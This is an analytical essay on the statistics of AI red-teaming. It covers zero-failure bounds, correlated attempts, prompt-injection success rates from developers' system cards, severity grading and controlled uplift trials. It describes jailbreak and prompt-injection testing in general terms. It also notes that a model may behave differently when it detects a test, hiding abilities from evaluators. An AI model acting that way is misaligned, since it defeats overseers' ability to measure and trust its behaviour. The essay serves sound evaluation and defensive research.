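Headcount and hours are both necessary because neither determines the other. If 480 people spent one hour each, the total would still be 480 hours and the bound would still be one find per 160 hours, but none of them would find a problem that takes a skilled person 20 hours to uncover. The bound doesn't reflect this because it assumes a steady rate of discovery, while testers learn as they go and may make their most important discoveries late.

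The row for attempts is the most flattering in the table and the hardest to defend. A red-teamer reads each reply and uses it to choose the next message, so if she has misunderstood what the model can do, all 160 of her attempts may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore argues that an expert who sends a hundred such messages has run one trial. A second independent trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur considers counting linked attempts as separate trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse these formulas in their own favour.

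On this view, the invented campaign has 12 trials if the testers worked separately, but it might have only one if they shared notes in a group chat every evening. The bound for a single trial is 95%, so a clean result would rule out almost nothing.

Between these extremes, statisticians measure how alike the attempts within each group are. The intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$, is 0 if attempts by one tester are no more alike than attempts by different testers, and 1 if a tester's attempts all succeed or all fail together. With $m$ attempts in each group, the standard correction divides the sample size by the design effect:

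$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 160 attempts per tester and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 16.9. The 1,920 attempts are then worth about 114 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.16% to about 2.6%. With $\rho = 1$, they are worth only 12, the number of testers. Kaur notes that using the reduced sample in the zero-event formula is only a rough method, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each tester has an individual success rate. With $\rho = 0.1$, this model gives a bound of about 0.9%. The two bounds differ by a factor of about three, but both are several times higher than 0.16%. A developer could estimate $\rho$ from logs if the testers had some successes, but outsiders can't even begin without the headcount.

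The same calculation applies to the real results. If the four organisations that tested Astra count as one trial each, the upper bound is 53%, so OpenAI's null result alone cannot rule out that half of all comparable organisations would find a qualifying jailbreak. Counting each organisation as one trial is pessimistic, because each may have sent many people who worked separately, but OpenAI did not publish the numbers needed to justify a smaller figure. The upper bound from automated tests is much smaller. Astra falsified no data in Apollo Research's 20,000 control runs, which gives a bound of about one in 6,700 if the runs were independent. All of those runs were in one simulated research task, though, so the bound may not hold for others.

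### How far a clean result should move a reader

The upper bound gives a range of rates, but a regulator or customer usually wants to know whether a model is acceptable. Kaur treats this as a choice between two hypotheses and calculates how much a clean result should shift belief from one to the other. The work is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. It has had less scrutiny than a reviewed paper, but the mathematics is elementary and easy to check.

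Kaur begins with a riskier model, which gives harmful answers at a rate $p_u$, and a safer model with a rate $p_s$. In most of the examples the safer model fails half as often. The chance of a clean result from $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p_u)^n$ for the riskier model and $(1-p_s)^n$ for the safer one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

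A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely either way and so carries no information. A ratio well below 1 means the riskier model would seldom have produced such a clean result. To update, the reader multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by $\Lambda_0$.

Suppose a developer tests a model on AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, this clean result has a 59% chance of occurring. If the rate is 0.05%, the chance is 77%. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so a reader who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability should fall from 50% to about 7%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence when harmful answers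 would have been common enough to show up in 520 attempts.

How far the odds should fall before a release depends on the cost of being wrong. Kaur sets the target ratio at one divided by the product of two numbers: the starting odds, and how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release 100 times as costly needs a ratio of 0.01. The number of clean attempts required is

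$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)]},$$

where $\tau$ is the target ratio. The table gives the results when the safer model fails half as often as the riskier one.

| Rate of harm in the riskier model | Attempts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
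| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many attempts to test for. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can move belief under a fixed testing budget. Relabelling or regrouping the same results afterwards cannot raise the ceiling. With a budget of 100,000 independent attempts, no clean result can halve the odds if the riskier model's rate of harm is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements.

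The conclusion about rare harms depends on the budget and on the comparison with a model that fails half as often, and a reader may dispute either choice. Apollo made 30,000 runs of a single task with Astra, so 100,000 attempts no longer looks like a natural limit for software, although independent attempts are harder to get than runs. Distinguishing a riskier model from one that never fails takes only about half as many attempts. For a harm with a rate of one in 100,000, the number needed to halve the odds falls from 138,629 to 69,315, which is within Kaur's budget. Much rarer harms still require too many attempts under either comparison.

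The scoring rule also affects where the limit falls. A stricter grader who counts borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate, which is easier to test. A developer could therefore learn more from the same attempts by also counting lesser warning signs, but a summary that mentions only severe findings omits that information.

Recalculating Kaur's tables gives the same figures, apart from rounding, but some of the surrounding descriptions do not match them. In one place, Kaur compares a clean result with a single harmful answer in 520 attempts and finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This is correct but could mislead, because at that rate a single failure also points towards the safer model. The riskier model would fail about five times in 520 attempts and the safer one between two and three times. At a rate of 0.1%, a single failure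 points towards the riskier model and outweighs a clean result, as most people would expect.

Kaur also overstates how far existing benchmarks fall short, putting the gap for rare harms at three orders of magnitude. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need 299,572 attempts to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%. The largest benchmark in the comparison has 2,100, about 140 times too few, which is a gap of two orders of magnitude. A table caption also describes two results as two orders of magnitude apart, but the table lists them as 3.17 and 2.92 bits, where one bit halves the odds. None of these errors affects the main argument.

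### Could these testers have found anything?

The formulas so far assume that testers will recognise a dangerous ability when they run into it, and that enough attempts will eventually uncover it. Neither is certain with human testers. Twelve testers who don't know what a dangerous answer looks like could each spend 40 hours on a dangerous model and report nothing severe.

In a positive control, the developer tests this directly by counting how many testers find an ability it knows a model has. If 9 of the 12 succeed in 40 hours, the chance that all 12 would miss the same ability in the new model is $0.25^{12}$, less than one in ten million. If only one succeeds, that chance is $(11/12)^{12}$, or 35%, so a null result would be unsurprising even for a dangerous model.

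Testers' chances of finding an ability can therefore matter more than their number. If three testers each had a 75% chance of finding it, all three would miss it 1.6% of the time. Their clean result would be much stronger evidence that the ability is absent than a clean result from 12 testers with a one-in-twelve chance each. The comparison holds only if the control gives testers the same time as the real campaign, which is another reason to publish the hours.

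Kaur applies the same idea to the likelihood ratio, replacing the harm rates with the chances that a procedure finds harm in an unacceptable model, $q_1$, and in an acceptable one, $q_0$. If a campaign finds harm in 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean campaign divides the odds that a model is unacceptable by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much for a harm rate of 0.1%. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and no published campaign supplies real ones. Still, the example suggests that skilled red teaming might provide useful evidence about harms that benchmarks cannot test.

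The rate at which testers report harm in acceptable models, $q_0$, matters because testers who almost always report harm cannot tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones. If they report harm in 90% of acceptable models and 90% of unacceptable ones, a clean result is equally unlikely in both groups and does not change the odds that a model is acceptable. Readers cannot detect this problem if a developer publishes only the success rate of its attacks. Measuring $q_0$ is also difficult because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

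Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models suitable for positive controls, and that almost none report how often their testers succeeded on them, but gives no count for either claim. Positive controls also have limits. The reference model may be easier to probe than the new one, and a success rate from 12 testers is only approximate. The new model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and Astra's reasoning often included remarks about being tested. If the new model hides an ability that the reference model shows freely, the control will overstate the testers' ability to find it.

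### What hours do not measure

Two campaigns with the same headcount and hours can differ in who the testers are, what they can see and what they are looking for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* covers 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. It lists thirteen ways their instructions varied, including the testers' expertise and the time allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. An hour from a virologist and an hour from a crowdworker add equally to a published total, but the virologist would be much more likely to recognise a dangerous answer about viruses.

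What a null result means also depends on the testers' access. An hour of outside testing on Astra probably covered less than an hour of OpenAI's own testing, because the outside testers could not see the model's private reasoning.

Whether the safeguards were on matters even more. As with Claude Fable, a null result with them on may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's abilities. Such a result would not cover a less restricted version that the developer later gave to selected customers, or stolen model weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

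The testers' attempts may also be unrepresentative, and a clean result bounds the rate of harm only for attempts like theirs. Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Most of those users were not attacking anything, so this does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

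#### An experiment on instructions

Instructions are the only factor in this group that has been tested in a controlled experiment. The researchers took instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. They had a language model rewrite each set to name one of three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body or to the mind) at one of three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The least detailed version named only the broad kind of harm, the middle version named a subcategory, and the most detailed version added a specific example.

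One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks under each set of instructions, and the researchers ran them against five openly available models. This gave 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Because the attacker and method stayed the same, the researchers could attribute differences in the results to the instructions and the target models.

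| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: without, with | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Definition of harm: without, with | 18.7%, 15.1% |

Switching the target model typically changed the odds of a harmful reply by a factor of about 1.31, and switching the kind of harm named in the instructions changed them by a factor of about 1.24. By this measure, the kind of harm testers are told to look for matters nearly as much as the model they are testing. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a frontier model as the attacker, and then as the target.

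The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than one would expect from 20,812 attacks, because the researchers did not vary these features. These features came with the original five sets of instructions, so the comparison is between five source texts that also differ in other ways, which is the unit-of-analysis problem again. The evidence on the level of detail is stronger because the researchers controlled it, but the overall differences are only about two percentage points. The statistical model, including the differences between target models, explained about 10% of the variation in outcomes. The study also had no human testers. People may follow instructions less literally than a language model does, or may ignore them once they find something interesting.

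Some combinations showed larger effects. One target, GLM-5.2, gave harmful replies to 13.9% of attacks when the instructions named only physical harm in general, and to 5.1% when they named a subcategory. If the attempts were independent, a tester making 20 of them would find nothing 5% of the time under the general instructions and 35% under the narrower ones. The model, attacker and number of attempts would be the same in both cases, and the system card would report the null result in the same words.

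The researchers conclude that finding few harms in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that an exercise cannot show the absence of harms that nobody asked the testers to look for. When publishing the instructions word for word could help attackers, they suggest describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions instead, so that readers would at least know whether the testers had examples, how much time they had and which harms they were looking for.

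## What is lost without success rates and severity grades

When red-teamers do find something, readers need an attack success rate to know how often the attacks worked and a severity breakdown to know how much harm the successes could have done. Both measures depend on choices that the developer also has to publish.

### What an attack success rate counts

The invented campaign's success rate is 2.5%, or 48 successes in 1,920 attempts. To calculate it, the developer has to choose a set of harmful goals, the number of attempts at each goal, a rule for success, a grader and a way of pooling the results. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

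Pooling attempts by goal can change the success rate a lot. Suppose the 12 testers made 32 attempts at each of 60 goals, and 48 attempts succeeded. Many researchers count a goal as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. The 48 successes might all belong to two goals, or each might belong to a different one, so the testers could have achieved anything from 3% to 80% of the goals. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider the term "attack success rate" misleading because researchers usually use it for the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that succeed.

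Some requests in a red-team test may be harmless, and a model that answers them will look unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 test requests that another group had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The group that wrote the requests had reported its highest success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, in this category.

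For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. They conclude that practitioners construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and measures, rather than simply discovering it. Practitioners' academic backgrounds also influenced whether they treated red teaming as exploration or classification.

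Graders add errors of their own, because they miss some real successes and flag some harmless answers. If a grader catches a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, a model with a true rate of $\alpha$ will on average score

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If 2.5% of attacks succeed, a grader that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures will report a rate of 4.2%, and nearly half of the successes it reports will be false alarms. A reader who knows the grader's two rates can work back to 2.5%. Anthropic writes in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model that graded its browser tests may raise false alarms but has "near-perfect recall". Readers can therefore tell that the reported rates err on the high side, but not by how much.

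### Repeated attempts

A rate of 2.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had a 2.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.975^{100} \approx 92\%.$$

Real attempts are rarely independent. A model may refuse some requests every time and comply with others fairly often. Suppose that 25% of attempts succeed on a tenth of the goals and none succeed on the rest. The average success rate is still 2.5% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each goal the attacker has achieved only 10% of the goals. Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises this share. Even for an attacker who does not learn, the expected share after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2.5% to 92%, and the average rate is not enough to narrow that range.

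Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect in two of Meta's Llama 2 models. They tested the models with 100 harmful requests under 49 settings, some of which made the answers more random, and sampled 49 answers to each request under each setting. Under nearly all the settings, about 20% of single answers succeeded. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests then had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

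Published results that give success rates for both one attempt and many show how far attempts in real tests are from being independent. The last column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% at 200 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% at 200 | 75% |
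| Claude Opus 4.5, computer use, standard thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% at 200 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63.0% at 100 | 38%, 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

All the tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The rates for coding and computer use come from Anthropic's card and are for models without extra safeguards. Anthropic shows the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5 as a chart, and the figures here come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The row for GPT-5.6 Sol gives Anthropic's figures for a competitor's model, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

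In every row, the observed rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, slightly at 10 attempts and by a lot at 100 or 200. Almost all attacks seem to fail in some scenarios, while in others an early attempt succeeds. The single-attempt rate and the rate at 200 attempts therefore can't replace each other. A company worried about mass phishing, where each victim receives one attempt, would look at the single-attempt rate, while one worried about an intruder who keeps trying needs the rate at 200.

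### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

For its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that adjusts its attacks as it goes. In the computer-use tests, all 200 of Shade's attempts per scenario failed against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, and Anthropic wrote that the model had "fully saturated this benchmark".

Anthropic's tables do not give the number of scenarios, but it can be estimated from the percentages. Every non-zero computer-use rate at 200 attempts (14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%) is a multiple of one fourteenth, and every coding rate at 200 attempts is a multiple of one fortieth. If there were 14 computer-use scenarios, a true failure rate of up to 19% is plausible despite the perfect score. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to become less safe with Anthropic's safeguards switched on, as its rate at 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, but with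 14 scenarios that is a difference of only one.

For GPT-5, released three months before Opus 4.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a different test, in which staff inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and an automated grader checked each answer against policy. Depending on the category, between 0.1% and 0.5% of answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5 were unsafe, and between 2.2% and 6.6% of those from the faster version. The card gives one score per category and does not show how the scores change with more attempts. A rate of 0.5% would grow to 63% over 200 attempts if the attempts were independent, but would stay at 0.5% if each request either always or never worked. Opus 4.5's 10.0% in coding lies between the two, so readers cannot use these figures to say which model resists persistent attackers better. The tests also cover different harms, since Opus 4.5's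 concerns hijacked agents and GPT-5's concerns forbidden answers.

More than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours testing GPT-5 for OpenAI, or about 12 hours each. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement compared anonymised answers from GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 on planning violent attacks. They judged GPT-5's safer 65.1% of the time (95% interval 63.7% to 66.5%). This result is carefully measured, but it only ranks the models. If both had given dangerous answers to every request and GPT-5's had been slightly less detailed, the testers could have produced the same 65.1%.

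Both cards include results from a Gray Swan benchmark, the nearest thing to a shared test, and both present them as charts. Press comparisons have been a poor substitute for directly comparable figures. VentureBeat compared the two cards and listed a single-attempt coding rate of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 against 89% for GPT-5. The 4.7% is the Gray Swan benchmark figure, while Anthropic's coding rate was 0.3% or 0.7%. The 89% came from outside firms that tested GPT-5 before OpenAI had patched it, and VentureBeat adds that the rate fell below 1% within two weeks. Comparing GPT-5's 0.5% with the 63.0% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, which are also genuine figures, could lead to the opposite conclusion. VentureBeat warns in the same article that the attack surfaces, attempt counts and success criteria differ.

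#### Later cards

Both companies have changed their tests since then. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in coding tests with thinking on and no safeguards, and on 2.09% with safeguards. Without safeguards, the older Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.3%. The newer model may have been easier to hijack, but it seems likelier that Shade had improved, since Anthropic had promised stronger attacks after Opus 4.5 defeated the computer-use test. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it assessed prompt injection partly with a new benchmark, so those figures may not be comparable with earlier ones either.

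Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI also moved towards measuring repeated attempts. Its GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 plots multi-turn jailbreak results against the attacker's budget, and the model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. This measure is stricter than the one in the GPT-5 card, but the text doesn't state the curve's values.

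GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model that appears in both companies' latest figures. In Gray Swan's tests with 15 attempts, its rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The attacks and Sol's settings may have differed between the two. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% directly with Astra's 8.5% is therefore risky, since those figures come from the same two sources. Comparing each model with Sol is somewhat fairer. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's results, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. This comparison still assumes that the differences between the tests affect every model's rate in the same proportion.

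One developer's figures can also differ from test to test. In OpenAI's internal prompt-injection tests, the share of attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If the lower score was Sol's, Astra cut failures about eighteenfold, compared with roughly threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. In a separate launch post, OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. The remaining 8.5% happens to match Astra's Gray Swan rate, but it is a share of requests, while the Gray Swan rate is the chance of success over 15 attempts.

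### How serious the successes were

If a rude joke and working malware both count as successful attacks, they raise the success rate equally. Severity grades distinguish them, ideally using written definitions that cover how much harm could follow, how many people it could affect and how much the model's answer adds to what an attacker could already find.

Suppose a second developer runs a campaign as large as the invented one, with the same number of successes.

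| Grade | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 | 6 |
| Moderate | 7 | 42 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 |
| Successes out of 1,920 attempts | 48 (2.5%) | 48 (2.5%) |

Both developers can truthfully write "Red teaming found no severe concerns" and add that attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. But the second campaign had six times as many successes of moderate severity. If one moderate success counts as ten low ones, the total harm is 111 points in the first campaign and 426 in the second. The weight of ten is arbitrary, but the second total is higher under any weighting that treats moderate harm as worse than low. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 31% chance of at least one moderate-severity success against the first model and an 89% chance against the second.

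Developers sometimes describe the severity of red-team findings without giving counts. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 with more than 70 internal experts and software that generated almost a million adversarial conversations. OpenAI reported that tailored attacks "may occasionally succeed" and that their harms were "generally limited to moderate-severity". If one in 10,000 of those conversations succeeded, there would be about 100 successful attacks, and if one in 100 succeeded, there would be about 10,000. Either number would fit OpenAI's description, and "generally" allows for some harms that were more severe.

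In another exercise on GPT-5, two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection. They reported 47 findings, and OpenAI describes 10 of them as "notable". It does not grade the 10 or explain why it did not consider the other 37 notable, though some may have been duplicates or errors. OpenAI says that it fixed some problems before release and planned further work on others, but it does not say how many findings were in each category.

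Grades also depend on the grader. Suppose two reviewers independently grade the 48 successes in the first campaign. The first reviewer calls 7 moderate and the second calls 10 moderate, including 5 that both call moderate. Both call 36 others low, so they agree on 41 of 48, or 85%. Because most of the findings are low, the reviewers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here it is about 0.50. Of the 12 findings that at least one reviewer called moderate, they agreed on only 5.

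Disagreement between reviewers matters most when it determines the published summary. If one reviewer had graded a single finding severe and the other had graded it moderate, the claim of "no severe concerns" would have depended on how the developer settled that disagreement. A severity table with both reviewers' counts would let readers see how close the result was.

OpenAI has published an agreement figure for the different task of finding factual errors in GPT-5's answers. Its automated grader agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to be right and the humans had missed errors. Factual claims can be checked against right answers, but two careful reviewers may disagree about how much a harmful answer would help an attacker, and further checking may not settle it.

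### When rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack method works better. They compare this to a medical trial, where the difference between 65% survival on a new drug and 40% on the old one means little if one group was followed for two years and the other for three. A published attack success rate likewise estimates some underlying quantity, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker achieves a certain kind of goal. Comparing two rates is meaningful if their underlying quantities are comparable and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

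Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely cited comparison of two automated attack methods measured success differently for each. The newer method succeeded on 89% of goals and the older one on 31%, but the newer method sampled 392 answers for each goal and took the best, while the older one used a single answer. A goal with a 1% chance of success per answer will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. To show the effect of repetition alone, they sent another study's 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any attack technique. The model gave at least one answer that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The graders were different, so this is a rough comparison.

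A comparison of success rates can be invalid even when the two tests have identical designs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with the same true success rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The grader might score one model at 60% and the other at 46% because it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more successes on the second. The paper cites a real case in which another group noticed that its graders often marked a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

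*Red Teaming*, an earlier version of this argument, concluded that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". A developer could cite that as a reason not to publish any rates. The VentureBeat table supports that position to some extent, since it shows what happens when rates are presented without the conditions they were measured under.

The rest of the argument supports publishing rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what a rate measures, compare only like quantities, check that the test requests are really harmful, and report the grader's accuracy separately for each model and method, all of which makes a published rate more informative. They also complain that researchers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculations out of released code, so nobody can check whether a comparison is sound. Withholding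 the rate as well would make checking even harder.

Summaries without numbers still compare models. OpenAI called Astra "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Microsoft's red team rated GPT-5 "on par with or better than" o3 in most critical areas. These are the same kind of claim as two rates side by side, and they are true only under the same conditions. The mismatch over GPT-5.6 Sol came to light because Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a rate and the number of attempts. If both had written only "significantly more robust", nobody outside the companies could have noticed it.

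OpenAI already publishes some results as the argument suggests. In the Astra card, it reports safety scores for several models on its current tests and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change. It also retests older models instead of copying their old scores.

The case against calculating a success rate is strongest for open-ended probing. Chouldechova and colleagues say that their framework does not cover red teaming that aims only to show that a problem exists, and that such work need not produce a measurement. Testers who follow whatever looks promising have no fixed set of goals, so 48 out of 1,920 partly reflects what they chose to try. A developer can still publish the number of attempts, the number of successes and their severity grades, and say that the ratio does not estimate how often an attack on the released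 model would succeed.

A developer who wants a comparable success rate has to plan for it before testing begins. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often cannot make rates comparable afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. The team had to run new experiments because other researchers' logs were not detailed enough. For human red teaming, a log would need to record the goal, model version, tester and grade for every attempt, including failed ones.

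## What a claim of no meaningful uplift needs behind it

An attack success rate measures how often attacks produce harmful answers, but those answers do damage only if they help someone do something. Uplift measures that help. A developer who reports "no meaningful uplift" is making a claim about what people can do, and each word of the phrase needs evidence or a decision behind it.

### What the phrase claims

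"Uplift" needs a comparison group and an outcome. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance without it}}.$$

The people without the model still have web search and other ordinary tools, as a real attacker would. If 20% of novices finish a task with the model and 10% finish it with only the internet, $U$, the ratio of the two success rates, is 2.

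Uplift can be measured by a quiz score, a written plan or work at a laboratory bench, and a model may help a lot with one and little with another. Some researchers define uplift as reaching a level of skill instead of improving by a ratio. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, uses "real uplift" to mean raising an untrained person's ability until they can competently perform a complex technical task. By that definition, doubling a novice's quiz score from 5% to 10% would not count as real uplift.

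A claim of no meaningful uplift needs to state how large an uplift would count as meaningful, and researchers should preferably set that threshold before the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should concern safety researchers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, planned their trial to detect a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%, just over twofold. A ratio also needs to be reported with its baseline, because doubling a 5% success rate adds five successful people per hundred, while doubling a 40% rate adds forty.

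A claim of no meaningful uplift needs a confidence interval that excludes the size of uplift chosen as meaningful. Suppose that size is a doubling, and two trials both estimate a ratio of 1, meaning no uplift. A reader can reasonably rule out a doubling if the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 1.4, as in the first trial, but not if it runs from 0.3 to 3, as in the second.

### Testers' opinions and controlled trials

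Developers use "no meaningful uplift" to describe findings from two kinds of evidence. Either experts question a model and judge whether its answers would help an attacker, or researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team exercises usually stop once the model produces harmful content, without testing whether a person could use it. These exercises also rarely include a comparison group working with ordinary tools. Experts can still report useful findings, such as an error in an answer that would ruin the work. But an expert who concludes from the answers alone that a model gives no uplift is guessing at the difference between two groups that nobody tested.

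Even participants in a controlled trial can misjudge how much a language model helps. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a randomised comparison at RAND, which it calls a "red-team study". One team said it had got the information it needed from its language model, then received the lowest score of the 12 main teams. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people using language models rated them as less helpful by the eighth week than in the second, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Yet the group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

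### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues describe their trial as the largest and longest of its kind. From late June to late August 2025, people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had one member on the trial's advisory board but, according to the researchers, had no authority over the design.

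The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks used harmless materials to imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Graders did not know which group had submitted each sample. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, but later cut the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth because participants had received only small volumes of material. They made this change before learning who had used a model.

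Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The P value was 0.759, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

The group with models did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

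Because so few people finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a language model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned result. The 21 steps out of 22 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones.

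### One-line summaries of the trial

A developer could shorten these results in many ways.

| Summary | Do the results support it? |
|---|---|
| "Models did not significantly increase completion" | Yes, P = 0.759 |
| "Models gave novices no uplift" | No, the interval includes a ratio of 2.62 |
| "Novices with models did worse" | True of the counts, but the difference is one person |
| "Models made novices 1.4 times as successful" | Only with the interval and the label "post hoc" |
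| "Models significantly improved cell growing" | Only among regular attenders, without correction for testing several tasks |
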